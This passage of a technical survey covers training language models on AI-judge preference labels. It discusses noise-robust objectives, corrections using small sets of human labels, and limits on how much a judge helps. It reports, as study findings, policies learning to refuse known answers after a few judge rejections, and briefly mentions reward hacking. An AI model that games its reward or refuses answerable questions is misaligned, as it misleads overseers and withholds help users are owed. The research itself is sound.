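The policy then trains on $w$ as a soft target, and η moves towards the average $w$ over that annotator's labels. A judge that labels the whole dataset counts as a single annotator.

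In log-odds, the target is the policy's current margin plus a constant:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = h + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With η at 0.9, the constant is 2.20. The target moves ahead as the policy approaches it, so there is no stopping point. When the policy already favours A strongly, RE-PO behaves almost like DPO with a hard label. The two differ when the policy contradicts the label. At a margin of −6, DPO's push is nearly 1, while RE-PO's is about 0.02. Cao, Xu and colleagues describe such a label as flipping the direction of training. But as long as η is above 0.5, an up-to-date $w$ is always larger than $P$, so the push towards the label becomes very small but never reverses.

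They tested RE-PO on answers that reward models had labelled, with AlpacaEval 2 for grading. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The 7-point gain on Mistral required a starting reliability of 0.9. With 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was only 2 to 3 points. RE-PO also helped with the human labels in MultiPref, where it could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. The gains there were 3.0 points on Mistral and 4.4 on Llama. Cao, Xu and colleagues warn that if the starting model has badly wrong preferences, the method may trust the wrong labels.

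*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) does allow labels to be reversed. Its method first runs ordinary DPO and then gives every label a weight between 0 and 1. A label keeps a weight of 1 if it matches the policy's preference or conflicts with it only mildly. The weight falls as the conflict grows, and at 0 the policy trains on the opposite label. The policy's win rate did not fall as the researchers raised the share of flipped labels from 10 to 30 percent. It also stayed above that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, so the gain can't come only from repairing flipped labels.

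These two methods treat as unreliable the same labels that AMaPO weights most heavily. Which approach is better depends on whether the policy or the judge is more often right when they disagree. AMaPO is better suited to training a weak policy with a strong judge, while the other two methods are better suited to a policy that has already learned good preferences from other data.

### The same pair under each objective

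The table shows the margin at which the example pair stops and how strongly the loss still pushes at a margin of 2.94. A negative push lowers the margin. The last two columns use the human share of 0.60 instead of the judge's 0.95. The required margin is the log-odds of the label, the weight is $2q-1$, and ε is 0.1 in the methods that use it.

| Objective | Stops at, label 0.95 | Push at 2.94, label 0.95 | Stops at, label 0.60 | Push at 2.94, label 0.60 |
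|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | never | 0.050 | never | 0.050 |
| Label smoothing | 2.20 | −0.050 | 2.20 | −0.050 |
| rDPO | never | 0.175 | never | 0.175 |
| Soft target | 2.94 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.350 |
| GDPO | never | 0.060 | never | 0.071 |
| Required margin | never | 0.500 | never | 0.073 |
| Weight on a hard label | never | 0.045 | never | 0.010 |
| RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | never | 0.044 | never | 0.044 |

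Early stopping and conflicting labels keep the "never" rows finite in practice, but the objectives still differ a good deal in how much of the judge's overconfidence they pass on. A required margin amplifies it, while a soft target reproduces it. Label smoothing with a large enough ε limits it, but also lowers confidence on pairs where the judge was right to be confident.

No objective in the table can distinguish a justified confidence of 0.95 from an unjustified one. If people split 95–5 on one pair and 60–40 on another, but both pairs have the same label and the same current margin, they get the same weight in the update. RE-PO and Luo and colleagues' method also use the policy's current preference, which helps when a wrong label conflicts with what the policy has learned elsewhere, but not when the judge is consistently biased. If the judge always prefers longer answers, the policy learns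 the same preference, and the biased labels then look reliable.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. Suppose the true margin $d$ is known, and an annotation is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even the best possible test then misclassifies the annotation with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is 5 percent for a pair with a 95–5 split and 40 percent for a 60–40 split, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A real method must also estimate the margin from the same doubtful labels. Telling the two kinds of 0.95 apart requires information from outside the judge, such as a sample of human labels.

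### Tests with miscalibrated labels

None of these studies trained the competing objectives on labels with deliberately inflated confidence, so the comparison above rests on the mathematics. The robustness tests mostly flip labels at random, making them point to the wrong answer. This doesn't reproduce overconfidence, because an overconfident label usually points to the right answer but exaggerates how much better that answer is.

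Afsharrad and colleagues came closer by moving the human ratings one level up or down the scale. With every label moved, their ordinal method scored between 80.8 and 84.6 percent on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 percent on the original labels. The learned thresholds had shifted to compensate. The researchers did not run the test on soft targets, required margins or weights. Those methods fix the value of each level in advance, so a systematic shift should do more damage. Learned thresholds can only correct an error that affects all pairs in a similar way, so they can't correct for a judge that exaggerates on contested pairs but is accurate on clear ones.

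Some evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the size of a reward matters separately from the ranking. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how raters use a scale, which changes the size of reward margins but not which answer scores higher. The researchers trained a Qwen-2.5-7B policy with PPO on PRISM prompts, once with the original rewards and once with the corrected ones. Training with the original rewards collapsed once the policy had drifted far from the starting model (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1 or more), while training with the corrected rewards remained stable. Both reward models ranked every pair the same way, so measuring ranking accuracy would not have revealed any difference between them.

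## Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Collecting more AI labels can't average out a judge's consistent bias. But if people also label a small sample of the same pairs, comparing their labels with the judge's shows how far off the judge is on average, and the developer can subtract that error from estimates based on the large AI-labelled set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It began as a way to estimate averages, and several research groups have since built it into preference training.

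### Estimating the bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. The judge labels $N$ pairs, and on $n$ further pairs the developer collects both the judge's label $\hat z$ and a human label $z$, where 1 means A is better and 0 means B is. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-\hat z_j).$$

Say the judge prefers A on 80 percent of 10,000 pairs. On the 200 pairs that people also labeled, the judge prefers A 78 percent of the time and people prefer A 72 percent of the time. The judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points on those 200 pairs, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 is 74 percent.

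The developer doesn't need to know why the judge favours A. Correcting for a specific bias is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from a judge's rankings, which helped where length was unrelated to quality. On news summaries, where human scores also rose with length, the correction lowered the success rate at picking the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

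The price of the human comparison is extra noise. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z-\hat z)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 AI labels, the first term hardly matters, and the second depends on how often the judge and people agree. If they agree on 75 percent of the 200 pairs, $z-\hat z$ is 1 or −1 on the other 25 percent, so its variance is 0.25 − 0.06² = 0.246. The standard error is then about 3.5 points, worse than the 3.2 points from the 200 human labels alone. At 90 percent agreement, it is about 2.2 points.

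A developer can avoid the loss by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight λ in both sums. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\hat z)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)},$$

which never does worse than the human labels alone, apart from the error in estimating λ itself. For the example, it gives:

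| | 75% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 72.0 ± 3.2 | 72.0 ± 3.2 |
| Basic correction | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 74.0 ± 2.2 |
| Best λ | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Correction with best λ | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 73.6 ± 2.1 |

When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) interprets ρ² as the share of human labels that the judge saves. A judge that agrees with people 75 percent of the time saves 12 percent of the labels, and one that agrees 90 percent of the time saves 55 percent. Even a judge that tends to contradict people saves some labels, because λ can be negative.

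In practice, AI labels may save few human labels on chatbot preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on 68 percent of comparisons. If the two models being compared are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, its correlation with human votes is about 0.37, and using it saves 13 percent of the human labels. A better judge might not help much. If people split 70–30 on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with 70 percent of individual votes and saves only 16 percent of the labels.

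The formula also needs a random sample of pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume nobody chose the pairs based on earlier votes, so a developer who sends people only selected cases needs a different formula. The method also assumes the human labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that two such corrections beat a small set of expert labels on average, but it scored them against the experts' own labels. The same procedure would have corrected one judge towards a different target for each of Narayanan's two panels.

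### The same correction inside a loss

A training loss is also an average over labelled pairs, so the same correction works there. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO and call the result DB-DPO, for debiased DPO. With $h$ again as the policy's reward margin for the first answer over the second, and $\ell(h,z)$ as the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, the corrected loss is

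$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h_i,\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(h_j,z_j)-\ell(h_j,\hat z_j)\big].$$

The weight $w$ adjusts for human-labelled pairs that come from another source, such as an old public dataset. It is larger for answers that the developer's own model is likely to write. Xia and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that tells the two sources apart.

The bracket simplifies to $-(z-\hat z)\,h$, which is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it pushes the margin towards the person's choice, and the push doesn't weaken as the margin grows.

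This can correct overconfidence as well as wrong verdicts. In the earlier pair, the judge's label was 0.95 and the human share was 0.60, so the AI label's push is $0.95-P$. Human votes on similar pairs add $0.60-0.95=-0.35$ on average, which makes the total $0.60-P$, and the margin stops at 0.41 instead of 2.94. Rounding the judge's label to 1 doesn't change the result, because the average correction becomes −0.40. But each vote is a noisy correction, either 0.05 or −0.95 with the unrounded label, and it affects pairs without human votes only through the parameters they share with pairs that have them. The human sample therefore has to contain many pairs of each kind that the judge gets wrong.

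Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the starting model's, minus the usual drift penalty. This probability is a win rate, so DIPO estimates it much as in the opening example, with the policy as model A. At each step, the judge compares newly written answers, and DIPO corrects the resulting estimate with the human-labelled pairs, weighted by how likely the two models are to write the answers in them.

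Both methods assume that the human and AI data have the same distribution of prompts and that the human data cover the kinds of answer the policy writes. DB-DPO also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy flexible enough to represent them. Neither needs an unbiased judge. In the error bound for DB-DPO, the term for human labels grows with $(\nu/n)^{1/4}$, where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the human labels does. Halving the term itself takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions, where the exponent is 1/2.

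In the experiments, 20 percent of the pairs had trusted labels and a deliberately biased judge labelled the rest. For film reviews, the judge favoured whichever text came first. For summaries it favoured longer texts, and for dialogue it favoured text that it would be likely to write. It agreed with the trusted labels 63 to 67 percent of the time. The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against answers from the dataset for the other tasks. "Pooled" means training on both kinds of label without correction.

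| Task and grader | DPO, pooled | DB-DPO | DPO, all trusted | IPO, pooled | DIPO | IPO, all trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% | 89.5% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
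| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% | 59.1% |

DB-DPO closed 29 to 55 percent of the gap between pooled and fully trusted labels. However, no people took part. The trusted labels came from the sentiment model for reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, so the experiments show that one model's labels can correct another's. The differences on the dialogue task are also small compared with the margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure.

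DIPO performed worse than its theory might suggest. Xia and colleagues clipped its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 to keep single pairs from dominating, but their proofs cover unclipped weights. A variant with an extra term for the trusted labels reached 75.8 percent on summaries graded by Haiku, but they note that this term also halves the effective drift penalty, which may explain part of the gain.

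When only 5 percent of the prompts (about 740) had trusted labels, DB-DPO still beat pooling on summaries by 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, it led by 0.4 points, which could be chance.

### A test with human labels

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, tried nearly the same loss on image generators, using real human choices between pictures. They kept 1,250 human labels and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label another 3,750 pairs. Pooling the two sets barely helped, much as Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels for summaries. The results were measured with PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. On the larger generator, SDXL, the score was 22.57 with the 1,250 human labels alone, 22.61 with pooling, 22.83 with the corrected loss,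 and 22.84 with 5,000 human labels.

The correction helped less when there was less bias to remove. Qwen agreed with people on about 83 percent of these pairs. On a second dataset, where it agreed on 93 percent, the correction raised the score only from 22.52 to 22.55.

About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model had made them. With ties excluded, they preferred the corrected model to the pooled one 54.1 percent of the time overall and 57.3 percent for visual quality. They preferred the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0 percent of the time. The correction therefore recovered some of the value of the missing labels, though less than PickScore indicates.

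When Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen with CLIP, an older model that matched people's choices only 50 percent of the time, the corrected score stayed close to Qwen's, even though labels at chance level should carry little information about people's preferences. Part of the gain may therefore come from the loss, which gives human labels more influence where they differ from the judge's, rather than from information in the judge's labels.

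The judge must also be independent of the human labels used to correct it. If the judge learned from those labels, it will match them unusually well, and the correction will be too small. When the image model labelled its own training pairs, the correction added only 0.05 to the smaller generator's PickScore, compared with 0.20 for Qwen's labels. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on human labels should keep a separate set for the correction.

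### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction always retains some of the noise in the human labels. In the win-rate example with 75 percent agreement, a million AI labels would still leave a standard error of about 3.0 points. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the same floor applies to training gradients, and they get below it by allowing some bias. At each step they combine three gradients:

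$$\hat g=a\,g_{\text{human}}+b\,g_{\text{AI, large set}}+(1-a-b)\,g_{\text{AI, small set}}.$$

The first and last use the same small set of pairs, once with human labels and once with the judge's. Setting $a=1$ gives an unbiased correction. A smaller $a$ lets through a share $1-a$ of the judge's bias $B$ but reduces the noise. If $V$ is the lowest variance an unbiased correction can reach with unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

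$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V}.$$

For the win rate, a bias of 6 points gives $a=0.80$ and a typical error of 2.7 points, a small improvement on 3.0. If the bias were only 1 point, $a$ would be 0.10 and the error about 1 point. The improvement is therefore large when the judge is nearly unbiased, but 200 human labels can't establish that it is, because they measure the bias with a standard error of 3.5 points. ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. Its guarantees assume a new sample of human labels at every step, but real training reuses the same few.

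Frankel and colleagues tested the method on reward models with human labels for 5 percent of the pairs and smaller reward models as judges. The last four columns show accuracy on held-out preferences:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
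| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scorer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ABC-Align did best in every row, including the last, where the judge's scores were random. Random scores carry no information about quality, and the unbiased correction gained nothing from them, so ABC-Align's 5 points there must have come from something else. Mixing the gradients may reduce overfitting to the few human labels, which may also explain some of ABC-Align's lead in the other rows.

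Frankel and colleagues also ran DPO on UltraFeedback. ABC-Align ranked 72 percent of held-out pairs correctly using 5 percent of the trusted labels, while ordinary DPO ranked 68 percent correctly using 30 percent of them. But UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and the researchers simulated the judge by flipping 10 percent of those labels at random, so the experiment doesn't test a judge with consistent biases.

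### Estimating error rates answer by answer

Instead of subtracting the judge's average bias, a developer can estimate its error rates and work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches. Let μ be the chance that the judge turns a true 1 into a 0, and ν the chance of the reverse. Then

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{judge's share}-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

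For the judge with 75 percent agreement, μ is 0.13 and ν is 0.55, and the estimated win rate is 78 percent instead of 74. The method is fragile with a weak judge like this one because the denominator is small. Here it is only 0.31, so dividing by it more than triples the 2-point gap between the judge's figures on the small and large sets.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each answer, because an answer that ignores a clear instruction gets fewer wrong labels than one that trades practical help against sympathy. Its labels are pointwise, meaning that each rates a single answer as good or bad. One label per answer isn't enough to count errors, so a small network predicts the error rates, μ and ν, from the text. Training adjusts the network until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers, using optimal transport, a method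 that matches two sets of points with the smallest total distance. The reward model then learns from a loss that uses these rates. If μ and ν both equal ε for every answer, this loss is the rDPO loss.

The researchers kept trusted labels for 5 percent of the data and flipped some of the other labels, at rates that varied by answer. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

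| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The policy improved too. Qwen3-8B trained with these rewards scored 0.79 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.67 without correction and 0.75 with the best competing method. Separate error rates clearly matter when errors vary this way, but the researchers built that variation into the data, and the wrong labels did not come from an AI judge.

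### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save in evaluation. In their setting, each answer's true score and the judge's score are both 0 or 1, and the developer wants the model's average true score. With a random sample of true scores, no unbiased method beats the correction with the best λ, so using the judge is equivalent to having at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many true scores. They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50 percent but no higher than the model's average score. So a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges can at most double the effective number of true scores.

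Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, it also marks ten correct answers wrong, so half of its 20 "wrong" verdicts are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is then 0.44, and each true label is as informative as 1.8 true labels would be without the judge. High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of true labels needed. A judge that marks a random 90 percent of the answers correct agrees with the truth 82 percent of the time and has no bias on average, but it saves no labels.

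The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can at most quadruple the value of a human label. The win-rate example with 90 percent agreement also falls outside the condition, because model A wins only 72 percent of the time. In that example, the judge makes each human label as useful as 2.2 labels without the judge.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, to slightly above two for a model a little less accurate than the judge. When the judge gives probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the prediction-powered correction, under a corresponding condition on the recalibrated probabilities.

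The theorem concerns measuring a model, and only part of it carries over to training one. The floor that Frankel and colleagues derive for training has the same form, but with the correlation between gradients in place of the correlation between scores. So it is fair to infer that more AI labels can't make up for a shortage of human ones in an unbiased correction. The factor of two doesn't carry over, because no result links the correlation between gradients to whether the judge is more accurate than the policy, and because a training method can accept some bias. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from a weaker judge, and it is consistent with Pham and colleagues' near-match using a quarter of the human labels. It does apply directly when the developer evaluates the trained policy. Once the policy answers questions as accurately as the judge can mark them, an unbiased estimate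 of the policy's accuracy needs at least half as many verified answers as it would without the judge.

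## How good a model trained on AI feedback can get

Training on AI feedback eventually stops improving a model, for one of three likely reasons. The judge may lack the knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones. It may have a consistent bias, which the model then learns. Or the model may learn to produce answers that score well without being good, so further training raises the score but lowers quality. Each sets a quality ceiling, the best quality a model can reach by training on a given source of feedback.

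### Matching human feedback on 2023 models

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback directly, using PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 on labels from the largest, trained another copy on human labels, and asked people to rank the results alongside a baseline without preference training. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to favour length, so the researchers also estimated the win rates at equal length:

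| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size, against baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

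AI and human labels worked about equally well on these two tasks. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where raters assessed each reply separately. The raters judged 88 percent of replies harmless for the RLAIF model, 76 percent for the RLHF model and 64 percent for the baseline.

The policies performed about equally well even though human labels produced more accurate reward models. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 79 percent of held-out human preferences, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 74 percent. On helpfulness, the figures were 76 and 68 percent. Lee and colleagues also found that labels from a simpler judge prompt gave a more accurate reward model but a worse policy. So a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good the policy will be.

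Using a much weaker judge did little harm. The largest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78 percent of summary pairs, the middle one on 74 percent and the smallest on 63 percent. People in this dataset agree with one another on 73 to 77 percent of pairs, but the judges' figures come from an easier subset where the annotators were confident. At equal length, the policy trained with the smallest judge beat the baseline 59 percent of the time, the same as with the largest judge. One possible reason is that when the small judge chose a summary by its position, averaging over both orders gave a label near 0.5, which has little effect on training.

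In direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to that model's 66 percent of the time. A policy can therefore learn to write better answers than its judge does.

Training on human and AI labels together brought no benefit. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But Lee and colleagues only pooled the two kinds of label. Frankel and colleagues later got better results from combining them, using the human labels to correct the AI ones.

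These experiments don't show how good a model trained on AI feedback can get. The policy was a small model that started out much weaker than the largest judge, so it had plenty of room to improve with either kind of label.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

A developer with a strong judge could instead have that model write answers for the policy to copy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many RLAIF recipes at the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised win rates by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, matched or beat the full recipe on every base model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged, its feedback added little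 or nothing, and the same was true when Claude filled both roles.

The test even favoured RLAIF, because the model that gave the feedback also graded the results. Much of the benefit that developers had credited to AI feedback seems to have come from replacing a weak teacher model with a strong one.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training can only reinforce answers that appear in the data. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but copying the teacher worked better because the student's own samples contained no top answers to reinforce. The preference labels came from the true quality scores, so a better judge would not have helped. The lack of top answers can't be the whole explanation for the real experiments,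 because one answer in each pair there came from the teacher.

The base model also mattered more than the answers it learned from. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 percent when trained on preferences between its own answers, and 68.5 percent when trained on preferences between Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0 and 47.6 percent on the same two kinds of data.

The critique applies mainly to models that are catching up with a stronger one, because a developer training the strongest model available has no better model to copy. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the critique to human feedback, because people often prefer longer and more detailed answers than they would bother to write.

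### How little of a judge's knowledge reaches new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to test whether the judge's knowledge limits how good the policy can get. If it does, a judge that knows more facts should produce a policy that gets more facts right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 separate test questions.

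The graders included an answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that saw the reference answer, and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw only the question and the answer. The open judges gave a probability that the answer was correct, and Yue and Vance used a threshold to convert it to a yes or no. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50 or 35 percent of answers. Three of the judges were so confident that they needed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998 to reach 35 percent.

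The table gives results for PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The reward is recalculated from the true answers, and 100 would mean every answer was right. The last two columns are for a separate test on capitals of former states that the policy knew before training.

| Grader | Reward, Qwen | Reward, Llama | Known capitals refused, Qwen | Known capitals refused, Llama |
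|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge shown the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.5 | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepts 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepts 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

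Training with a knowledgeable grader clearly helped, but hardly any of the gain came from the grader's knowledge. Training mostly taught the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32 samples and a vote. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which answered by a vote over 32 samples per question. The untrained policy abstained on the questions where its samples agreed least, and it abstained as often as the trained policy did. Across both models and three datasets, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the reference-reading judge scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically clear.

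With the three knowledgeable graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes happen even when the grader has no outside knowledge. After subtracting them, Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge corrects about one answer per hundred new questions.

Mistaken verdicts about single answers didn't carry over to new questions either. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. The policy had memorised specific wrong answers without learning anything general from them.

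Yue and Vance attribute this to the fact that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the policy must answer new questions without the judge. Trivia is an extreme case, because learning that one answer is right gives the policy almost no help with the next question. A judge's knowledge might carry over better in mathematics, where the same method solves many problems.

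### Twelve verdicts that switched off a category

A judge's biases about a whole kind of question carried over very well to the model trained on its feedback. Before training, Llama knew 187 capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge, it refused to answer 98 percent of the questions about those capitals, none of which it had trained on. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of present-day countries.

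Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the answer received a reward of 0 instead of 1 because the judge's threshold was about 0.98.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections onto the training questions, set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand, and changed nothing else:

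| Of the 12 correct answers, rejected | Unseen former-state capitals refused, Llama | Refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The reward for abstaining may explain why four rejections did so much damage to Llama. With four of the 12 rejected, the grader accepts about 8 answers out of 17, or 47 percent, so refusing every question of this kind gets slightly more reward than answering every one. A policy that learns to refuse them all will also refuse capitals that its judge would have accepted. Llama refused 62 to 95 percent of those capitals, depending on the judge.

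The damage also occurred with a more lenient grader. When the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the 12 verdicts from all accepted to all rejected raised Llama's refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named about 95 percent of the capitals it had been refusing to give, so training had not erased them.

Pooling judges didn't help, because they had low confidence in the same answers. An equally strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the 12 answers. After training on these votes, Qwen refused 85 percent of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, and Llama refused 95 percent. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal this loss either, since policies trained with equally strict but random rejections refused about as many questions they had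 previously answered correctly, but across more kinds of question.

The same thing happened to a second category, questions like "In what country is X?". On new questions that Llama had answered reliably before training, policies trained with strict judges refused 83 percent, those trained with random rejections refused 42 percent, and those trained with the answer key refused 3 percent.

Training against an answer key can also make a policy refuse to answer. On one dataset, the key listed so few accepted wordings that 37 to 39 percent of correct answers were marked wrong. Llama learned to refuse 70 percent of new questions and scored slightly lower than it had before training.

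Preferences about the form of an answer also generalize. When Yue and Vance rewarded long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This sometimes improves accuracy. On one dataset, Llama learned from one judge's feedback to answer in full sentences, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

Developers can check for this problem before training. They can run the judge on the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and count the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most of the answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop giving those answers during training.

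These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers a few words long, under a penalty that kept the policies close to their starting point. Yue and Vance tried one open-ended task, about when to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as correct, although human annotators agreed with those decisions on 93 percent of the items they settled.

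### The policy as its own judge

If so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy might not need an outside grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over both models and three datasets, this method scored 0.2 points below training with the real answer key. The policies also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals.

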